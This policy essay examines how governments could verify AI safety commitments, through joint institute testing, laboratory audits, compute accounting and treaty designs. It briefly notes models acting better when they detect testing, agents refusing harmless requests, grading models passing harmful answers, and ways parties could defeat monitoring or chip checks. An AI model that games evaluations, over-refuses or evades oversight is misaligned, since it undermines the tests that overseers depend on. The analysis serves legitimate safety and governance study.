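Checking whether a document has been published is nearly as easy, and researchers have already done this for the Seoul commitments. Checking whether a document is true is harder, and sometimes the wording makes it impossible. In the White House accord, the companies "believe" that each company "should" introduce certain controls. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a writer whose team negotiated binding security agreements for the US government objects that nobody could prove such a sentence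 false. The deadlines the companies accepted in December are easier to check, because a company either has an outside auditor by the end of the year or doesn't.

An auditor can pick one of a developer's claims and ask for the records behind it. If the developer reports 300 attempts to break its safeguards, it should have 300 dated transcripts. This already works wherever a company opens its files. But the company might have made 3,000 attempts and handed over only the 300 in which the safeguards held, so the auditor also needs the logs from the computers that ran the test.

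Spending is simple to check when a government pays into a common fund, because the fund can confirm whether the money arrived. Research that a company pays for in-house is much harder to check without an agreed definition of safety, since the company could count work that mainly makes its chatbot more pleasant to use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading developers have sometimes fallen short of promises to invest in safety. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to work on controlling very advanced AI. Fortune reported a year later, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible never received it. Outsiders had no accounts to check. A promise to give a stated sum to a named university would avoid most of these difficulties.

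### Three rounds of joint testing

Pre-release tests leave plenty of evidence, including the questions, the model's answers and the scores. But three joint exercises published by the international network of AI safety institutes show how honest laboratories can get different scores.

In the pilot of November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used school maths problems and a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their results:

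| Institute | Maths, per cent correct | Reading, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first maths score implied more than two and a half times as many errors as its corrected score. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's answers and the method the software used to pick out the final answer from the text.

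The gap of more than nine points in reading arose because the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. Both approaches are defensible, but they could lead to different legal results. If a rule required safeguards at a score of 80, the same model would need them in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore.

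The February 2025 exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model. On average, human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's.

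A third AI model graded the same answers. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. In the most common type of disagreement, the grading model accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. National law also complicated the testing. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for a copyright violation, because his work left copyright in Canada in 2016.

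Britain led a separate set of hacking tests in the same exercise. The members agreed on the instructions and software before starting, which saved time later, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The July 2025 exercise moved on to AI agents. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the other 23 per cent. Some failures came from faulty tools or from refusals of harmless requests, so the pass rates do not measure danger alone. Two grading models disagreed with people about 23 and 28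 per cent of the time, and were usually more lenient.

Britain, the EU and Australia ran the hacking tasks on two other models. Each deliberately varied different settings, so the results don't show how much their findings would have differed on an identical test. The choice of task set mattered most, and most other settings made little difference. Greater randomness in the answers hurt one model's performance. Seah and colleagues name Model E, while UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names Model F. Without the logs, a reader can't tell which account is right.

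The institutes also played unequal parts in the exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, and they found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them. The United States did not take part in that exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise.

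### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, a country accepts test results from abroad instead of repeating the tests. This would spare a developer from testing the same model separately for five governments, and countries without a testing institute could use the results. But if the United States had accepted Singapore's first maths score on trust, it would have accepted a wrong score, even though Singapore was acting in good faith. A country therefore needs an agreed testing method and access to the records, as well as confidence in its partner's honesty.

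Chemical regulators solved a similar problem with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of rules on how laboratories plan, perform, record and report safety studies. The rules date from the 1970s, when American inspectors found that a large commercial laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test, had falsified many of its studies. Under the OECD's 1981 decision on Mutual Acceptance of Data, if a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's test guidelines and GLP, regulators in the other members must accept its data. Some countries outside the OECD also take part, including India, Brazil and South Africa.

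National authorities inspect the laboratories and audit individual studies, following guides such as OECD's *Revised Guidance for the Conduct of Laboratory Inspections and Study Audits* (1995). According to RQA's *Monitoring Authority Responsibilities*, a training page for quality auditors, an audit aims to reconstruct the study from its records. If the report states that 50 rats received a dose, the inspector looks for records of 50 rats.

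The Irish National Accreditation Board monitors compliance with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) in Ireland and answers enquiries from foreign regulators, according to its *Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Compliance Monitoring Programme*. *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* describes on-site evaluations of each country's monitoring programme, so the inspectors are also checked.

Countries share data under this system but make their own decisions. A Japanese regulator that accepts an Irish study can still ban the chemical. That would suit the American and Chinese governments, which both want the final say over releases. An American regulator could accept a Chinese laboratory's record of what a model did on a hacking test and still reach its own conclusion.

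To make that possible, the laboratory would have to keep the exact model version, the instructions, every answer and the grading. A Chinese authority would inspect the laboratory and rerun a sample of the tests, and foreign experts would periodically examine the authority's work. Neither country is ready for this. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin, 2026) explains that China has no central body that specialises in AI safety. The White House accord seems to leave most American testing to the companies.

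AI is also harder to test than chemicals. An AI model can behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and a hacking test can become too easy within months, whereas a test for skin irritation stays useful for many years. Countries would have to recognise standards for how testing is done and keep replacing the tests themselves.

Existing agreements are more modest. Under a 2026 pact, the British and Australian institutes will share findings, work on good testing practice and may exchange staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. The two institutes could also test the same open-weight model separately, exchange complete logs and see whether each can reproduce the other's score. A Chinese institute could join the trial without access to any company's secrets. Poorer countries would need computing power to check the results themselves,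 which is why Adan and colleagues want every participant in joint testing to have direct access to the models and lead part of the work.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Confidential computing could let a Chinese institute test a closed American model with questions about hacking, even if the developer won't share the model's weights and the institute won't share its questions. Both sides would encrypt their material and load it into a protected part of a computer chip, which runs only a program that both have read. The program would release the score and a digital signature showing which program and model file it had used.

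Some AI chips already have such features, so the method is close to usable between parties who trust the chip's maker, but rivals have less reason to trust it. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems, and expect that a determined state could get around the protections until researchers make substantial progress. Cryptographers can also prove that a computer performed a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, but for a frontier model this would take far more computing power than the test.

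The developer could also load a less dangerous model than the one it sells. The institute could later put some of the same questions to the public product and compare the answers, though they won't match exactly because a model can answer slightly differently on different hardware. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, even when nobody cheats. The teams in the 2024 pilot found their software problem by reading each other's logs, which a sealed test would have hidden. Partners should therefore rehearse the whole procedure on an open-weight model first.

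### Staff, inspectors and computing sites

Conduct inside a laboratory is the hardest thing to check. In a working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how developers use thousands of AI chips over several months. The table adds on-site inspections to their list.

| Method | What it could reveal | How a party could defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
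| Whistleblower programmes | Secret projects and false reports | Using a small, loyal team or threatening staff | Could start within a year |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Coaching the staff | Could start within a year |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans | Secrecy and deception | In use, but hard to share as proof |
| Inspections at short notice | Undeclared equipment or activity | Delaying entry or moving evidence | Known from arms control, but needs agreed access |
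| Devices that read traffic between chips | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Tampering or disguised traffic | Needs research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that nobody declared | False readings or disguised work | Needs research |
| Security features in chips | Which programs the chips ran | Backdoors or altered chips | Partly available, but not secure enough |

The estimate for whistleblower programmes and interviews comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which proposes holding interviews in neutral places and offering asylum to people who report violations. How well a whistleblower programme works depends largely on how many people know the secret. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent with 200 people, but under 10 per cent with 20. These figures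 assume that employees decide independently, but in practice they influence one another, and a government that punishes their families could push both figures close to zero.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also allow challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a suspicious site. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed these since 1997, but no member is known to have requested one. A government may be reluctant to make an accusation it might fail to prove, or to provoke one in return.

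Inspectors could check a large computing site by comparing its available chip-hours with those its owner accounts for. If a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, it has 21.6 million chip-hours available. If the owner accounts for 20 million, the missing 1.6 million could be repairs and idle time, or a secret training run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic speed for a modern chip, the missing hours would allow about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is less than a quarter of the 10²⁵ threshold for the EU's strictest duties, but gaps of the same size at five sites would together exceed it.

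The sum works only if inspectors know about every site and can tell training apart from ordinary customer use. Satellites can be used to find large buildings but not to tell what the computers inside are doing. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026), the blogger David (in Somerville), who stresses that he is not an expert, judged that the technical tools were still not ready and that a treaty to pause training signed then would probably mean shutting data centres down. Chinese and Western researchers are at least working on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how far the United States and China could cooperate on it.

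### Do the easy checks miss the real dangers?

A sceptic could argue that outsiders can verify only the measures that matter least. A missing label on an AI-generated holiday picture harms almost nobody, but outsiders may have nothing to test if a company keeps a dangerous model in-house. Easy checks might do harm if a government presented a clean audit of labels as proof that its AI was safe. Baker and colleagues add that confirming a model meets a technical rule doesn't show that the rule reduces the danger.

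Verification can check things that matter a great deal, although the objection to relying on labels is fair. Inspectors under the START treaty counted nuclear warheads. In AI, an auditor can check how many times a developer tried to get weapons advice from a model, and the value of the test depends largely on that number.

Checks that often fail can still deter violations. If three independent checks each had a 20 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it about 49 per cent of the time. In the simple game between two rivals, a one-third chance of detection was enough to sustain restraint, but 49 per cent would not be enough if cheating promised a decisive advantage. The draft treaty makes the same argument about whistleblowers, whose existence alone gives a cheat a reason to fear being caught. However, the checks may not be independent, because a company that confines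 a project to a few loyal people weakens interviews, whistleblowing and foreign intelligence together.

Partial checks should work best against violations that need many people and a lot of computing power, such as training a frontier model in secret, and much less well against small ones. For example, a manager could switch off the monitoring for a single test with the help of one engineer, and the data centre's records would look normal. Evaluators who work in the laboratory all year are more likely to notice this than an inspector who visits by appointment.

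## Stricter measures on which governments disagree

Governments have not agreed to limit frontier training runs, although a secret run would be relatively easy to detect. Proposals for such limits, and several others that go beyond testing and disclosure, have serious supporters, but the United States and China have not agreed on a text for any of them.

### Slowing down together

In a coordinated slowdown, the leading developers would all slow or pause the training of new models at the same time. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one version in 2023. If a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop similar work until they have dealt with the danger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for slower development in his September 2026 essay.

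A country that pauses AI development alone gains little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

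President Trump refuses to slow AI development because he wants to keep America's lead. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, hours before he met Xi Jinping in September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the US Justice Department).

China's position is harder to establish. Trump's post claimed that Beijing also wanted to leave AI alone. But in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, which Stan quotes, Xi neither accepts nor rejects a slowdown. He asks for AI to stay under human control and for the two countries to draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". Trump may well be right, since China is promoting open models and AI cooperation abroad. A government can also call for human control and still race if it believes it can control whatever it builds.

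The EU regulates how companies build the most capable models but not how fast they build them. The 22 leaders who signed September's call for control, including Germany's, asked for mandatory tests but not a pause. Most developing countries want more AI sooner, so they would gain little from a slowdown unless it came with access to existing models.

### Licences and computing limits

Licensing would require a company to get permission before training a model, whereas most current rules apply only once the model is ready for public release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues in which cloud companies would refuse to serve unlicensed developers. An international body would certify countries that enforce common standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

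American opposition to licensing is strong, since even milder requirements failed in New York and California. Licensing would be a smaller change for China, which already approves some public AI services, though that approval comes after the model is trained.

Most of these proposals are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because governments can count chips more easily than they can measure danger. Scholefield and colleagues found that the proposed limits vary widely. The table adds the limits from MIRI's draft and existing laws.

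| Training operations | Proposal or law | What happens above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | International regulation |
| 10²² | MIRI draft | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ | Tolga Bilge | Only a joint international laboratory may train |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | Licence |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft | Ban |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI, a campaign group | International regulation |
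| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Strictest duties for general-purpose models |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge | Ban for everyone |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York | Published safety framework, for large companies |

The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so each figure mainly reflects how cautious its supporters are. The MIRI researchers estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so their ban would forbid anyone to repeat training at that scale, even though people can already download the model.

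Better algorithms also weaken a fixed limit, because developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review the limit at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest reviewing it as often as every couple of months. Diplomats rarely work that fast, so a treaty would probably have to let a technical body set the limit.

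### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the Global South Alliance and the scientists of the Beijing dialogue have asked for red lines, or outright prohibitions, but the United States rejects any global control of AI.

Some red lines restrict what governments do. A promise never to let AI decide on a nuclear launch is easy to understand, and the United States and China already share a non-binding version. Rules about what an AI system might do are much harder to write. For example, if a rule said that no AI may copy itself without human permission, it would be unclear whether this covered a model that copied itself in a test its developer designed to find out whether it could. Regulators would need an agreed test for violations before they could say who had broken the rule.

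The strictest measure is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Xi's wording about keeping AI under human control could also imply a ban if nobody can show how people would control such a system. Neither the Chinese nor the US government has drawn that conclusion. Trump also calls all AI "super intelligence", which would make a ban on superintelligence sound like a ban on the whole industry.

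### A treaty that pauses after a bad result

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which development continues unless an audit finds an unacceptable risk. It would work roughly as follows:

1. AI safety institutes set a computing threshold, which they can revise or combine with other measures.
2. Above the threshold, public evaluators test the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings.
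3. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management, including whether staff take safety seriously.
4. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the government concerned makes the developer pause.

Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one uses. Ideally the treaty would also cover military models, which the UN texts do not. Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership essential. Unlike several other designs, theirs does not exempt an international laboratory.

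A government that doubts the danger could accept this more easily than a ban, because it expects its companies to pass the tests. But the treaty depends on those tests, and they can't yet support such a decision. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti, who points out that a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. He wants tests whose results would persuade a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial with non-experts.

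The proposal is unclear about who bears the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model is safe enough, yet the pause follows only when they determine that it isn't. The most likely result is that an institute can't tell. The treaty could stop much frontier training if that uncertainty triggers a pause, but might stop almost none otherwise. Negotiators would have to settle this first, and I suspect the US and Chinese governments would disagree with the treaty's supporters about it.

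### A treaty that stops first

The MIRI researchers would halt large-scale training without waiting for anyone to find a dangerous model. They believe developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, which many experts think plausible, would justify a halt lasting decades if necessary.

Their draft would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for training above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

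Some arithmetic shows why the limit on chips is so low. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 16 chips would perform 10²² operations in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. But the researchers cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After two years at that rate, the same 16 chips could produce a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation model in about 200 days.

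The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, while acknowledging that such a restriction is controversial and normally a bad idea. It says enforcement should be feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

The United States and China would initially run the agreement through an Executive Council, and amendments would need the council's consensus. Members could respond to a forbidden project with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, even against a country that had never joined. A member that left would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Many developing countries would probably see this as two powers deciding who may use computing power.

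The MIRI researchers concede that their plan would give up benefits from AI, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets. They also acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist, so they sketch six stages, as a hypothetical path and not a recommendation:

1. Washington and Beijing issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
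2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. They build superintelligence safely.

The planned incident channel would be a small part of stage two. Governments would first have to give up something large in stage three, and the sketch contains no event or deadline that would move them to that stage.

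### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, so the talks show what can happen when a stricter measure reaches formal diplomacy. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restricts the rest.

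In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine states that abstained. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. When the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers.

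The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), while ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Both reactions are reasonable. Two years is faster than the five Washington wanted for drafting non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but any of the 128 parties can still block the result.

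Support for a treaty is broad but hard to measure. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted far fewer supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* than the October vote had suggested, though not every UN member belongs to the convention. IBTimes UK lists France and Germany among the countries that want a strict timetable for binding rules. But Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that draws on the Guardian, lists both among the opponents and says China supports a new protocol or is at least open to one.

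Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the consensus forum, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did for their 2008 treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not join that treaty. A similar one on autonomous weapons might still stigmatise them, but it would not bind some of the countries most able to build them. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because the same drone might or might not wait for a human decision, depending on its software.

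### Chips and human rights

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and has changed the limits several times. China argues that the controls hold back its companies, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The controls also hinder agreements unrelated to trade.

If the United States and China agreed to declare their large data centres so that each could check the other's testing reports, China's declaration might reveal chips that had entered the country in breach of American rules. The United States could use that information to find the smugglers, so China would have a reason to refuse even if it planned to keep the testing agreement. Chips that report their own location raise a similar concern. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese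 market, and Nvidia denied the allegation.

A shared limit on training could reduce the need for export controls, because countries could no longer use extra chips to train larger models. But they could still use the extra chips to run more copies of the models they had, so the United States might keep the controls.

Governments also disagree about human rights. The EU bans some forms of social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour, and wants international texts to refer to human rights law. In 2021, China approved a non-binding UNESCO recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. A ban with penalties would require governments to define mass surveillance, and either China or the EU would probably object to the definition.

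Verification could threaten people's rights. A government that tracks AI researchers to enforce a treaty could use the same records against its critics. The MIRI researchers admit that states could abuse such powers but think the present course is worse, because it might leave superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. Even if they are right about the world as a whole, the researchers being tracked could still be harmed.

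### Distraction or groundwork?

Critics of modest measures can point out that none of them slows the AI race. A company can label its images, publish a framework, report its accidents and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. Leaders can also claim to have acted, which reduces the pressure on them to adopt stricter measures.

Delay also makes a later limit harder to enforce. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a limit set at 10²⁴ today would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years to stop the same models, and inspectors would have many more computers to watch. The MIRI researchers add that governments may build secret data centres in the meantime. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a treaty would have to control its use as well as further training. On this view, a limit might no longer be enforceable after a decade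 of friendly preparation.

The first argument for modest measures is that the stricter ones depend on preparatory work. The conditional treaty can't work until institutes can judge a model's risk and accept one another's results. MIRI's draft requires chip records and tested inspection methods, and MIRI recommends starting now with hotlines and shared standards for tests on biological weapons. No government can create these in the week after a disaster, when the political will for stricter measures might appear.

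Scholefield and colleagues want incident reporting in place first because they think people may respond only to concrete harm. A shared record of accidents could persuade a government that now thinks the danger is exaggerated, whereas a stricter draft treaty would not. Joint work also gives officials practice in dealing with each other on small matters, where a broken promise does less harm.

The groundwork argument is stronger for measures that a later treaty could reuse, such as reports of large training runs and trials of inspection methods. A treaty would have little use for labels on pictures, although they may be worthwhile for other reasons.

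Modest measures would look more like groundwork for stricter ones if shared test results led a developer to delay or change a release, governments spent more on verification, and vague promises were given numbers and deadlines. They would look more like a distraction if officials cited the voluntary accords when rejecting binding rules, and if meetings became more frequent while AI training continued at the same pace.

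A change of position by a reluctant government would be more useful evidence than support from an enthusiastic one, which would probably back strict rules anyway. Examples would be the United States accepting a binding protocol on autonomous weapons when the experts report in 2028, or China declaring its largest training runs after a few years of exchanging test methods.
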